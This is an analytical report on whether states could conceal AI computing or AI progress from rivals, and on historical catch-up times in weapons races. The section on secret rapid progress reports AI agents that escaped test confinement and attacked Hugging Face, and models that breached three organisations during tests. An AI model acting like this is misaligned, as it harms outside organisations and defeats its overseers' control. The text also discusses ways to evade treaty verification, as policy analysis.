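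A state could make its data centres harder to find by disguising them. It could put the computers in a mine, generate its own power and pass off the digging as ordinary mining, or it could use a building that looks like a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is actively hiding its data centres, nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal, and they acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied disguise. Satellites could also see the digging for an underground site, as they could at Iran's Fordow plant.

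A hidden site of this size would be much smaller than the largest known AI data centres. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) lists the biggest operational AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, more than seven times as much. The hidden site would give off around half as much heat as the plutonium reactor in the National Academies' example, which infrared sensors can detect from space.

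A state could still do a lot with 100,000 H100s. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 of them, and better methods have since reduced the number of chips needed for a given result. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year, so 1,000 chips could do in 2024 roughly what 10,000 had done in 2022. If that continues, a site too small for the most advanced work this year may be large enough to repeat it two years later. A hidden data centre is therefore more useful to a state that is behind than to one that wants to stay ahead, because the leader needs the biggest sites, which are hard to hide.

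### Many small sites

A state might avoid building a large data centre by spreading training across distant sites. Chips must keep sharing their adjustments to the model's weights during training, so developers like to put them close together, with very fast connections. Researchers have been finding ways to make the chips communicate less. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reported that Google DeepMind had cut the bandwidth needed for training across distant sites by a factor of about 100. He pointed out that much AI policy is based on the idea that governments can control the technology by watching large data centres, and that distributed training undermines this idea.

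Scher and Thiergart describe how a state could split up AI training by building 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each instead of one site with 100,000. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, which falls in the range that Clymer's test did not cover. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each site if it had the chips. They argue that even if splitting up the work raised its cost by 30%, a government determined to break a treaty could easily afford it. Developers already split up training openly, though to a lesser degree. Google, for example, trained its early Gemini models across several data centres.

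The sites would also become harder to spot over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the work of a 6-megawatt site would take only about 2.3 megawatts in two years.

This arithmetic leaves out some difficulties. Each of the twenty sites needs its own guards, technicians and suppliers, and heavy data traffic between the sites might attract attention. The state also has to obtain 100,000 chips, so Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory and relying less on searches for buildings. Fewer than twenty factories in the world make these chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a million chips may be untraceable, about ten times as many as the state would need.

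This approach works less well against a state that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now because it would be too large and complex. But a state could instead understate the output of a known factory, much as a nuclear state could leave material out of its declaration. Outsiders would then have to estimate the true figure.

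### Data centres under the sea

Companies have already put small data centres on the seabed, where cold water does most of the cooling. Microsoft ran 864 servers off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed.

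They found the site could probably get enough power and cooling. It would need 150 to 200 megawatts, somewhat more than Scher and Thiergart's estimate for the same number of chips. Existing undersea cables carry far more power than this. The site would consist of 75 to 100 sealed capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

Repairs would be much harder. Meta's training of Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Many faults need someone to unplug a connector or clean an optical fibre, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. A state could install a great many spare parts and connections and route the work around each failure, but Teague and colleagues expect this to be very expensive and cause long delays.

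Once the site was running, rivals would have trouble finding it. In the most visible case the study considers, a compact cluster 100 metres wide gives off 200 megawatts of heat, which mixes into the top 10 metres of water. A current of 0.17 metres per second carries 170 cubic metres of water past the cluster every second, and the heat warms that water by about 0.3°C. Sea temperatures vary by this much anyway. Coastal currents are usually faster, so the real warming would be smaller.

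Sound would not help much more. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating sensor might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. In practice, the sensor would have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the listener would still have to identify the source.

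A rival would have a better chance of spotting the project during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables, and satellites can track them. The closest existing industry to capsule-making is submarine building, and 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. After construction, repair ships would keep returning to the same spot. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state with something to hide would do better with an underground site or a disguised factory on land.

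### How long would a hidden programme last?

The best-known estimate for a covert AI programme is of how long it would need to succeed, not how long it would stay secret. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. In July 2026 the group published Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan depends on the United States and China being able to check each other's chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a programme using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Of today's 20.2 million chips, 1.5% would be about 300,000.

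This conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that both governments have signed a deal and are enforcing it competently, that nearly all the other chips are in data centres each side can audit, and that the secret programme gets no new ones. The legal projects are also assumed to hold back on new methods, which leaves the secret one less to copy. None of this would be true in an open race, where the hidden programme could keep buying chips and reading other people's research. It would probably advance much faster, but so would its competitors.

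The estimate of how much a state could hide is also uncertain. The group's analysis, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal. American analysts would probably become suspicious before they had evidence that strong. The group's members disagreed about covert programmes while writing, and they still describe themselves as very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, is more confident. He says that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up because about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres, according to a summary of an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

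A small hidden programme would have to stay secret for more than a decade. Of the weapons programmes described in the previous section, only the Soviet germ-weapons industry clearly stayed hidden for longer than that. AI chips also wear out, so over ten years the programme would have to replace many of them, and each purchase could expose it. On this reckoning, it is more likely to be found than to win. The calculation changes if better methods allow the same work on far fewer chips.

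### Known buildings, unknown models

A leading state doesn't have to hide its data centres if it can hide what they are for. From outside, a data centre running existing models for customers looks the same as one training a new model. Scher and Thiergart think monitors could probably tell the difference by measuring each chip's power use and communications, but the monitors would need to be inside the building and have some access to the software. A new model, which is itself only a file, may not require any construction either, because its developer can train it on existing chips with better methods.

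American analysts had a similar problem with China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which they found but misjudged. An AI programme is harder to judge because it has no visible sign of success comparable to steam rising from a cooling tower.

Secrecy can no longer delay a rival's start, D in the first section's timeline. Anyone can see that the United States and China are building enormous data centres, and rivals already know they should hurry. A state can still hide the methods that would help others catch up, and how close it is to a given level of ability.

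Outsiders judge AI programmes mostly by their products, their publications and their effects on the world. Each of these sources has become less reliable or provides information late. In 2020 OpenAI described in detail how it designed and trained its GPT-3 model, and in 2022 Google published findings on how ability grows with computing power. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls on companies to return to publishing such details so that outside experts can follow their progress. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that effects on the world may take longer to appear if a developer uses its best systems only internally, for example to do AI research.

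Even an open programme can surprise people. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, wasn't working in secret, yet in 2025 it surprised many American security officials and researchers by matching American models at apparently lower cost, according to The Washington Times (2025). IFP, an American think tank, argues that the US government lacks a team of technical experts who could use research papers, code and indirect signs to predict what unreleased foreign models will be able to do.

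Events in 2026 showed how much a company's public models can differ from its internal ones. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a release that began in September with a limited group of organisations. The version available to ordinary customers refuses advanced requests about hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a version before release with those safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A foreign analyst who bought a subscription could not have directly measured the abilities the British testers saw.

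On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. Mathematicians could study the manuscripts, but they couldn't use the model or find out what else it could do. OpenAI chose when to disclose the results, and a state programme could have kept them secret.

Accidents revealed other unreleased work. At the end of July, Anthropic, another American AI company, disclosed that its models, including an internal one, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the public learned of some of them about three months late. In another case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced on 16 July that someone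 had attacked it a few days earlier. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own AI agents, which it was testing at the time of the attack, were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

These incidents became public because the models reached outside the company's own systems. A model used to improve training software might never do that.

### Could rapid progress be kept secret?

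Some people worry that a developer could use AI systems to design better ones, speeding up progress sharply without anyone outside knowing. A later section discusses how fast such automated research could go. Whether it could stay secret depends mainly on how many people and how much money it needs.

The developer would have several reasons to keep quiet. Its government might see a large military advantage in the work and treat it like any other secret weapon. News of a breakthrough would encourage rivals to spend more and try harder to steal it. A private company might also fear that the public would panic, or that its own government would shut it down or take it over.

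An advanced AI programme could also be easier to keep secret than earlier weapons programmes were. About a thousand people reportedly worked on South Africa's bomb, and any of them could have talked. If AI systems did most of the research, a small group of scientists might direct thousands of these systems. The developer could record everything the systems wrote, erase their memories, and prevent them from contacting anyone. It could use other AI systems to watch the remaining staff for signs of a leak. It would not have to build new data centres, because it could use the ones that serve its customers, and it could keep selling weaker models to fund the work. The programme might take only months, so it would not have to stay secret for years.

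The obvious objection is that many people would still know. AI companies have large staffs who are used to talking about their work, and moving most of them off the main project would be a sign that something had changed. Managers could give an innocent explanation, such as wanting a leaner team, and staff might believe it for a while. But newspapers already report on unreleased models. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests, and Reuters relayed the report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

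A leak also has to be convincing. If an employee announced that AI progress had suddenly accelerated, people might doubt it after years of exaggerated claims about AI. Documents or samples of the model's work would be more convincing, but they are harder to take out of the building. If the process took only a few months, officials might still be arguing about whether to believe the employee when it ended.

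The AI workers may also expose a secret programme. The argument for secrecy depends on their staying within the systems their developer confines them to, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not. They exposed a private test within days, and their developer, OpenAI, was not the first to notice. A programme that relied on thousands of AI systems would run the same risk on a larger scale, unless its controls were much better than OpenAI's were in July.

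Foreign spies are a bigger problem for a state than for a company that only wants to avoid publicity. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for much tighter security, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI laboratories. Outsiders can't check this claim, but if it is even partly right, the Chinese government could learn of a sudden American advance well before the American public, just as Soviet agents reported on the Manhattan Project while most Americans had never heard of it. Spies might also steal the model weights, which would end the American lead as well as the secrecy.

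The need for customers also makes concealment harder. Developers spend enormous sums on chips, and investors like to see growing sales. Customers also provide information that helps to improve the next model. Selling an older model solves part of this problem, but chips used for secret research can't serve customers at the same time. Someone who knew how many chips a company owned, and how many its public models needed, could calculate how many were left over. Outsiders currently have fairly good figures for how many chips a company owns but poor ones for how many its public models need, and the company could always say that the remaining chips were running routine experiments.

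A government could fund the work itself and do without customers. But its spending would have to pass through budgets and committees, where it could leak. The secret $9 billion request for the American spy agencies reached the press.

A state's ability to hide an AI programme also depends on how large the programme must be. In the online discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reply about hidden projects points out that sudden improvements which need far less computing power than the leading developers use have been rare. If that remains true, a secret leap is most likely to come from one of the largest developers, in buildings that rivals already photograph. Rivals could then focus on recruiting people inside a handful of organisations. This would matter especially to a state that hoped to deter a rival by threatening sabotage, since it would have to notice the leap in time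 to act.

The public could quite plausibly remain unaware of a programme for some months, because Anthropic's break-ins took about that long to come out even though the company disclosed them voluntarily. A rival intelligence service would probably learn sooner that something important was going on. It might have much more trouble working out how capable the new model was, the kind of question that analysts of nuclear programmes most often got wrong.

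## How long did rivals take to catch up in past technology races?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years and six weeks after the United States. In the other main technology races of the Cold War, the second state followed the first by between one month and five years. Other countries usually took far longer, often because they started late or never gave the work priority.

Knowing how the leader built a technology helps a rival less than one might expect. Soviet spies had a very detailed description of the American bomb by October 1945, but the Soviet Union took almost four more years to build one.

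### How the Soviet Union built its bomb

The Soviet Union had excellent nuclear physicists before the war and an official nuclear programme from 1939. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the German invasion of 1941 made this work a much lower priority. It resumed in 1943 as a small project with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. By then Soviet intelligence had been collecting material on foreign atomic research for some time. The table shows the most important deliveries, with the dates and sources that Ord lists.

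| Date | What the Soviets learned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | A summary of the MAUD report, a British study which concluded that a uranium bomb was practical | John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister |
| Early 1942 | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb | Several |
| March 1943 | Reactors could run on ordinary uranium and would produce plutonium, which could be used in a bomb | Probably Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme |
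| February 1945 | The United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium | Probably Donald Maclean, a British diplomat |
| March 1945 | Implosion, which squeezes plutonium with explosives, might be a useful technique | Unknown |
| September 1945 | Details of the explosive charges and of the initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction | David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory |
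| October 1945 | Very detailed information on the whole implosion bomb | Fuchs, who had moved to Los Alamos in 1944 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Ord also says that Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, described the implosion bomb in detail in October 1944, five months before the table first mentions the technique. One Soviet estimate put the total intelligence received at 10,000 typewritten pages.

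The reports of March 1943 corrected a serious mistake. A reactor needs a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. Soviet physicists had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator, and in 1940 they had calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. The news that the British and Americans were designing reactors for ordinary uranium was enough to make them look at other arrangements, and they almost immediately found one that worked, with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator in a lattice.

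They also learned from the same reports about plutonium, an artificial element that forms in a running reactor. Separating it chemically from the uranium around it is much easier than enriching uranium. This gave the Soviet Union a cheaper route to a bomb, but it needed a large reactor and the uranium to fill it.

The Soviets' worst shortage was uranium. In 1943 they had only a couple of tonnes. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes, and the American plutonium programme used about 500. A reactor moderated by heavy water, a rare form of water, needed only one or two tonnes of uranium, but the Soviets had almost no heavy water either. They asked their American allies for uranium and received a kilogram, which the Americans had deliberately left impure. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Soviet troops and scientists then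 found a stock of uranium in defeated Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, said this stock let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier.

The full Soviet programme began on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, when Stalin put the work under a special committee led by Lavrentiy Beria. Beria had run the secret police and could demand whatever labour and materials the project required. The Soviets took less care than the Americans to hide their work, perhaps because a programme that is behind has less to lose from spies. When a physicist got lost on his first visit to the laboratory in Moscow, he asked some children the way, and one told him it was over the fence, "where they're making the atomic bomb".

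### What the Americans published

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It covered enrichment, reactors and the production of plutonium, but General Groves kept out some subjects, including implosion. He had commissioned the report because he expected scientists who left the project to talk. With the report, they would know what they were free to discuss, and the government could prosecute anyone who went further.

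Historians disagree about how much the report helped the Soviet Union. Ord thinks it was of relatively little use because spies had already supplied much of its content. In his view, it mainly helped to confirm intelligence that was sometimes unreliable. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), considers it a serious loss for the Americans. He describes it as a checklist of problems and a primer for the thousands of engineers whom the Soviet government drafted into the project. Both could be right, because the published report was available to engineers who were not trusted with the stolen documents.

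The report also accidentally revealed to Soviet readers that reactor poisoning was an important problem. In reactor poisoning, a by-product of the reaction absorbs neutrons and can shut the reactor down. The first version of the report contained a sentence about it, which the Americans removed from the next version. Soviet readers noticed the deletion when they compared the two line by line.

### The test of 29 August 1949

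The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on the steppe of Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 but did not announce the test. The bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and about as powerful.

The United States found out within a week. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected unusual radioactivity on its filter papers. The Air Force's detection system had already raised 111 alarms, all with natural causes. More aircraft collected samples, and chemists found fresh debris from a nuclear explosion and estimated when it had happened. President Truman announced the news on 23 September. Two days later the Soviet news agency falsely claimed that the Soviet Union had possessed the weapon since 1947.

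The test surprised most American officials. Groves had expected the monopoly to last about twenty years. In the summer of 1948 the CIA thought the Soviets could have a bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The test came about fourteen months later. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion, repeated both dates. Bush and Conant had come much closer in 1944 with their estimate of three or four years.

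Groves had relied heavily on control of high-grade ore and on the supposed weakness of Soviet industry. But uranium is common in poorer ores, which a government can use if it accepts the cost, and the German stock covered the first needs. The forecasters also left out espionage. American codebreakers identified Fuchs only in 1949, so nobody making an estimate before then knew that the Soviets had the design. Bush and Conant didn't know either, but they assumed that any country with good scientists and technical resources could repeat the work.

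### How much time did the spies save?

Most estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union fall between one and three years. Ord reports a common range of one to two. Richard Rhodes, whose history Ord often follows, says two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of from the Smyth Report in August 1945. These dates are 29 months apart, so learning about plutonium early could have saved at most 29 months by itself. The Soviet project also had only about fifty people for much of that time. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), writes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one.

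A second Soviet bomb gives some support to Holloway's date. Soviet designers had been working on a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951. But they made it with plutonium from the first programme's plants and drew on experience from the 1949 test, so it doesn't prove what they would have done without stolen information.

Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time. The Soviets could not be sure the documents were genuine, so they repeated many of the measurements and calculations. He accepts that the intelligence removed a great deal of uncertainty. Two separate spies had described the same design, which made deception less likely, and the project's leaders had reason to believe Stalin would have them shot if the test failed. Still, checking a result is usually quicker than finding it, so a saving of a year or two seems more likely than none.

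The Soviet case can be put into the timeline from the first section, counting in years from the discovery of fission, which became public in January 1939. The American test came at T = 6.5. If serious Soviet work began in August 1945, D is 6.6, and the Soviets then needed C = 4.0 years:

window = 6.6 + 4.0 − 6.5 = 4.1 years

Dating the serious work from 1943 would make D earlier and C longer by the same amount, so the window would not change. If Holloway is right about 1951 or 1952, the window without espionage would have been about six or seven years. That would have been long enough for a leader that needed five years to exploit its monopoly, but the actual window was too short.

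### Other races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compiled dates for six technology races. The table converts his intervals between the first and second state into years and adds how long China took, because China entered all six races late. A fusion bomb gets much of its energy from joining light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful than a fission bomb. A missile with multiple warheads can send each one to a different target.

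| Technology | First | Second | Interval | China's delay after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4.1 years | 19 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years | 15 years |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 0.3 years | 13 years |
| Crewed spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 0.1 years | 42 years |
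| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 0.3 years | 12 years |
| Multiple warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years | 37 years |

The average interval is a little over two years, but it describes none of the six races well. In three of them, both superpowers already had large rocket programmes and were working in parallel, and the second finished within four months of the first. Those short intervals are little evidence of how fast a state can catch up from behind. The fission bomb and multiple warheads are better evidence, and in both races the second state finished between four and five years after the first.

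The dates also depend on what counts as finishing. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device that used fusion but got most of its power from fission. If that counts as a fusion bomb, the interval shrinks from three years to less than one. In the missile race, the American missile entered service first, but the Soviet Union was the first to fly one over its full range, in August 1957, fifteen months before the United States. The American astronaut who flew in May 1961 made only a suborbital flight, and the United States did not put a man into orbit until the following February.

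More important, the table contains only races that both superpowers finished. Germany and Japan worked on atomic bombs during the war but never built one. The Soviet Union tried to land people on the Moon but gave up in the 1970s, and no other state has matched the American landing of 1969. If the table included such cases, it would have no average interval, because some rivals have never caught up.

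The table also leaves out quantity. The Soviet test ended the American monopoly, but at the end of 1950, more than a year later, the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union about five.

Leads lasted much longer in earlier centuries. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years and made revealing the method punishable by death. Europeans did not learn to make porcelain until the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years after the Chinese. Modern rivals have scientific journals, trained engineers and industries of their own, so they can often work out what a leader keeps secret.

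Others have caught up even when the leader kept an idea secret. In the early 1970s, British government codebreakers discovered the two main methods of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics in the United States published the same methods in 1976 and 1978 without knowing of the British work. The invention was pure mathematics and needed no factory, so a few clever people could end Britain's lead.

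### Knowing that it can be done

A government that starts a weapons programme has to pay for it even if it gets no weapon. Ord compares this to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. In 1941 nobody knew how much an atomic bomb would cost. The British MAUD report estimated that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times as much. A cautious government might reasonably have spent the money on tanks instead. After Hiroshima, every government knew that the bomb worked, and the Smyth Report gave them an idea of the effort involved.

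Without that knowledge, scientists could stay stuck on a small mistake for years. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. So they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also arranged their uranium in layers and did not try a lattice until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

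British scientists made the same mistake about graphite, but the Americans later corrected them. The British also corrected the Americans, who had spent two years without realising that a uranium bomb must use fast neutrons. Slow neutrons would heat the bomb and blow it apart before most of the fuel had reacted. Allies who shared their findings could correct such errors quickly, and the Soviet Union was getting much of the same information through its spies.

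### Materials and money

A rival that stole the design of the atomic bomb still had to build plants to produce the plutonium. The American programme cost $1.83 billion by the end of August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices, and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. Ord calculates that two-thirds of the money went on building plants and only 8% on scientific work. Spies could save a rival much of that 8%. They could also save it from paying for methods that turned out badly, since the Americans had tried every promising route at once and their uranium bomb cost about three times as much as their plutonium bomb.

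The countries that followed the United States took longer to build an atomic bomb than it had. The United States needed just under three years from September 1942, when its government made the bomb a top priority and appointed General Leslie Groves to run the project. The Soviet Union needed four years from August 1945. Britain took almost six from its decision of January 1947, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. China took almost ten from January 1955, and lost Soviet help along the way. All three knew that a bomb was possible and had some information on how to make one, but none could spend as freely as the United States had during the war.

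A wider survey found even slower progress. In *Nuclear Proliferation*, a study for an American defence research institute, Blanc (2008) followed 52 countries over 57 years, excluding the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and sorted them by how close they had come to being able to make nuclear weapons. Most of the countries that reached one of the two highest levels took a decade or two to do so. Very few skipped much of the work by getting advanced technology from others. Blanc calls producing bomb material arguably the slowest and most expensive part.

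Many of these countries were not racing, however. Argentina set up its atomic energy commission in 1950 but reached the study's second-highest level only in 1990, then dropped back when it shut down an enrichment plant. The levels also depend partly on which treaties a country has signed, so a government could change its rating without any change in its technical knowledge. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how fast a frightened government could move, although it is a good guide to how states usually behave.

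Pakistan is a better test of what theft can do for a determined state. In the mid-1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan returned home with centrifuge designs stolen from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a supplier to a uranium enrichment plant. The designs made the project possible for a fairly poor country with little industry, but Pakistan probably still needed about ten more years before it could have assembled a bomb. It did not test one until 1998.

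### Design and practical skill

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began an experiment to find out whether a country without access to secrets could design a bomb. The laboratory called it the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, has published what the government has released about the experiment.

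The laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Pipkorn and David Dobson. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists had to design a weapon powerful enough to give a small country some influence over others, using only published sources. They could ask the laboratory to run calculations on its computers. A committee supervised them but communicated only in writing, because a facial expression might have revealed that their approach was right.

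They could have finished sooner with a gun-type uranium bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb instead because it was more efficient, had more room for improvement, and seemed to them a more interesting problem. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about speed than about interesting physics.

The experiment was expected to take a year. It took about three, with the physicists working part-time, and used about three person-years. Their design was detailed enough for a machine shop to make the parts. The weapon would have been too large for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a lorry. In 1967 the laboratory put it through a "hypothetical test". Dobson later recalled being told that the bomb would have been of the same order as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The designers thought their bomb would work without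 being tested, but saw no way to design a fusion bomb without testing.

The experiment is strong evidence that, by the 1960s, secrecy about the basic design of a fission bomb gave little protection. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, the physicists knew that a bomb could be built and could read twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. But they didn't have to make plutonium. The project's own estimates assumed that this would take a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, several hundred employees, and around $10 million a year in running costs. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, put the physicists in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

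Frank also pointed to tacit skill, the practical knowledge that people gain by doing a job and find hard to write down. He told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that real understanding was much harder to pass on. A machinist may know by feel when a part is right, and an experienced designer may see at a glance that a proposal will fail. The three physicists never had to cast plutonium or make explosive charges fire at exactly the same moment, so the experiment could not show how long a new country would take to learn these skills.

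### Are weapons getting harder to copy?

The economist Alexander Gerschenkron argued that late starters have "advantages of backwardness" because they can avoid the pioneers' mistakes and begin with the latest methods. For example, after three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, Soviet engineers took one apart and built a copy that flew in 1947. The Americans abandoned centrifuges for enriching uranium during the war as impractical, but small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States later made them work with fairly minor changes. They proved about 50 times as efficient as the other enrichment methods, so countries that started later didn't need to build gigantic plants like those of the Manhattan Project. China went from its first fission bomb to its first fusion bomb in under three years, compared with seven for the United States. But France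 took eight, so starting late doesn't guarantee speed.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two political scientists, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that the advantage of being able to copy the leader has largely disappeared for advanced weapons. A modern fighter has far more parts than an early one, and engineers often discover how they affect one another only when they assemble the whole aircraft. Much of the necessary knowledge is held by experienced teams and by companies that have spent decades building and testing similar machines. Stolen drawings are therefore less useful than they used to be, since a thief can see what the designers chose but may not know why they chose it or how to make it. The Gillis contrast Imperial Germany, which quickly matched Britain's new type of battleship before the First World War, with China, which struggled to equal the American F-22 stealth fighter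 despite extensive spying.

The dates for stealth aircraft give their argument some support. The American F-117 entered service in 1983, and no other state had a stealth aircraft in service until China's J-20 in 2017. The American monopoly therefore lasted about 34 years, more than eight times as long as its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Brow (2017), an American Air Force officer, compared radar, atomic weapons and stealth in the thesis *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* and also found that the advantage lasted longest with stealth.

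The long wait probably had other causes besides difficulty. The Soviet Union collapsed eight years after the F-117 entered service, and for much of the 1990s Russia could hardly pay for the aircraft it already had. Rivals could also respond without copying, and Brow notes that they had narrowed the American advantage considerably by building weapons meant to keep American forces at a distance. China put its J-20 into service about twelve years after the F-22, and by most outside estimates it has since built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s. How the two compare in quality is much harder to judge from outside. The Gillis are right that copying has become slow, but a rich state can wait out a delay of twelve years.

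A state must also be able to use the equipment it acquires. Brow applies a theory from Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much a state must spend to get it and how much its armed forces must change to use it well. Horowitz expects innovations to spread quickly when these demands are low. When they are high, many states will look for an alternative, such as an alliance or a cheaper weapon.

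Radar shows how much organisation can matter. A German inventor used a working device to detect a barge on the Rhine in 1904, and Germany had the stronger scientific tradition. But Britain had the advantage in 1940 because it had connected its radar stations by telephone to control rooms that could send fighters to the right place. Germany had good radar sets but no system as complete. Aircraft carriers show the importance of organisation even more clearly. Anyone could see what a carrier looked like after the First World War, but only the United States, Japan and Britain had learned to fight with fleets of them by the Second.

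The atomic bomb was expensive to make but fairly easy to adopt. An air force with heavy bombers could carry it without changing much else, and the Soviet Union had just copied a heavy bomber. The Soviet test may have alarmed Washington so much partly because a rival that had paid for the plants faced few other obstacles.

### Do rivals try harder when they fall behind?

How quickly a rival catches up also depends on how much it decides to spend. Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) models a contest in which two states work through several stages of research, and each adjusts its spending to its position. In the model, the laggard spends more the further it falls behind. Unlike a company, which can leave a market when it is hopelessly behind, a state can't leave the race, and losing may cost it its security. If the model is right, a long lead partly undermines itself by provoking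 the rival to spend more on catching up.

The Soviet bomb programme had only about 20 scientists in 1943 and became a national priority as soon as the United States had a finished weapon. This is consistent with the idea that states spend more when they learn they are behind. But in August 1945 the Soviets learned both that they were far behind and that the bomb worked. Either could have caused the increase in spending, and we can't tell from this case which did. The United States also increased its efforts after the Soviets launched the first satellite in 1957. Within a year the government had created a space agency and greatly increased its spending on science and scientific education.

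Other cases contradict the model. Britain fell behind in long-range missiles, cancelled its own in 1960 and bought American ones. The Soviet Union gave up its attempt to land on the Moon after the Americans had succeeded. Most of the countries that Blanc identified as wanting nuclear weapons stopped before they had any. A state seems to redouble its efforts when it is rich enough to have a chance, regards the leader as a threat and has no ally or cheaper weapon to rely on. The Soviet Union met all three conditions in 1945.

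A lagging state must also know it is behind. In August 1945 Germany's leading atomic scientists were prisoners in an English country house, where British intelligence recorded their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima, some at first refused to believe it. They had thought they were ahead, and during the war Germany had spent only a tiny fraction of what the Americans did on atomic research.

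## How far behind the leader are rivals in AI?

In 2026 most measurements put the best Chinese AI models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. That gap is much shorter than the four years or so the Soviet Union needed to match the American atomic bomb, but AI models improve so quickly that a few months can separate systems of very different ability.

### What the measurements count

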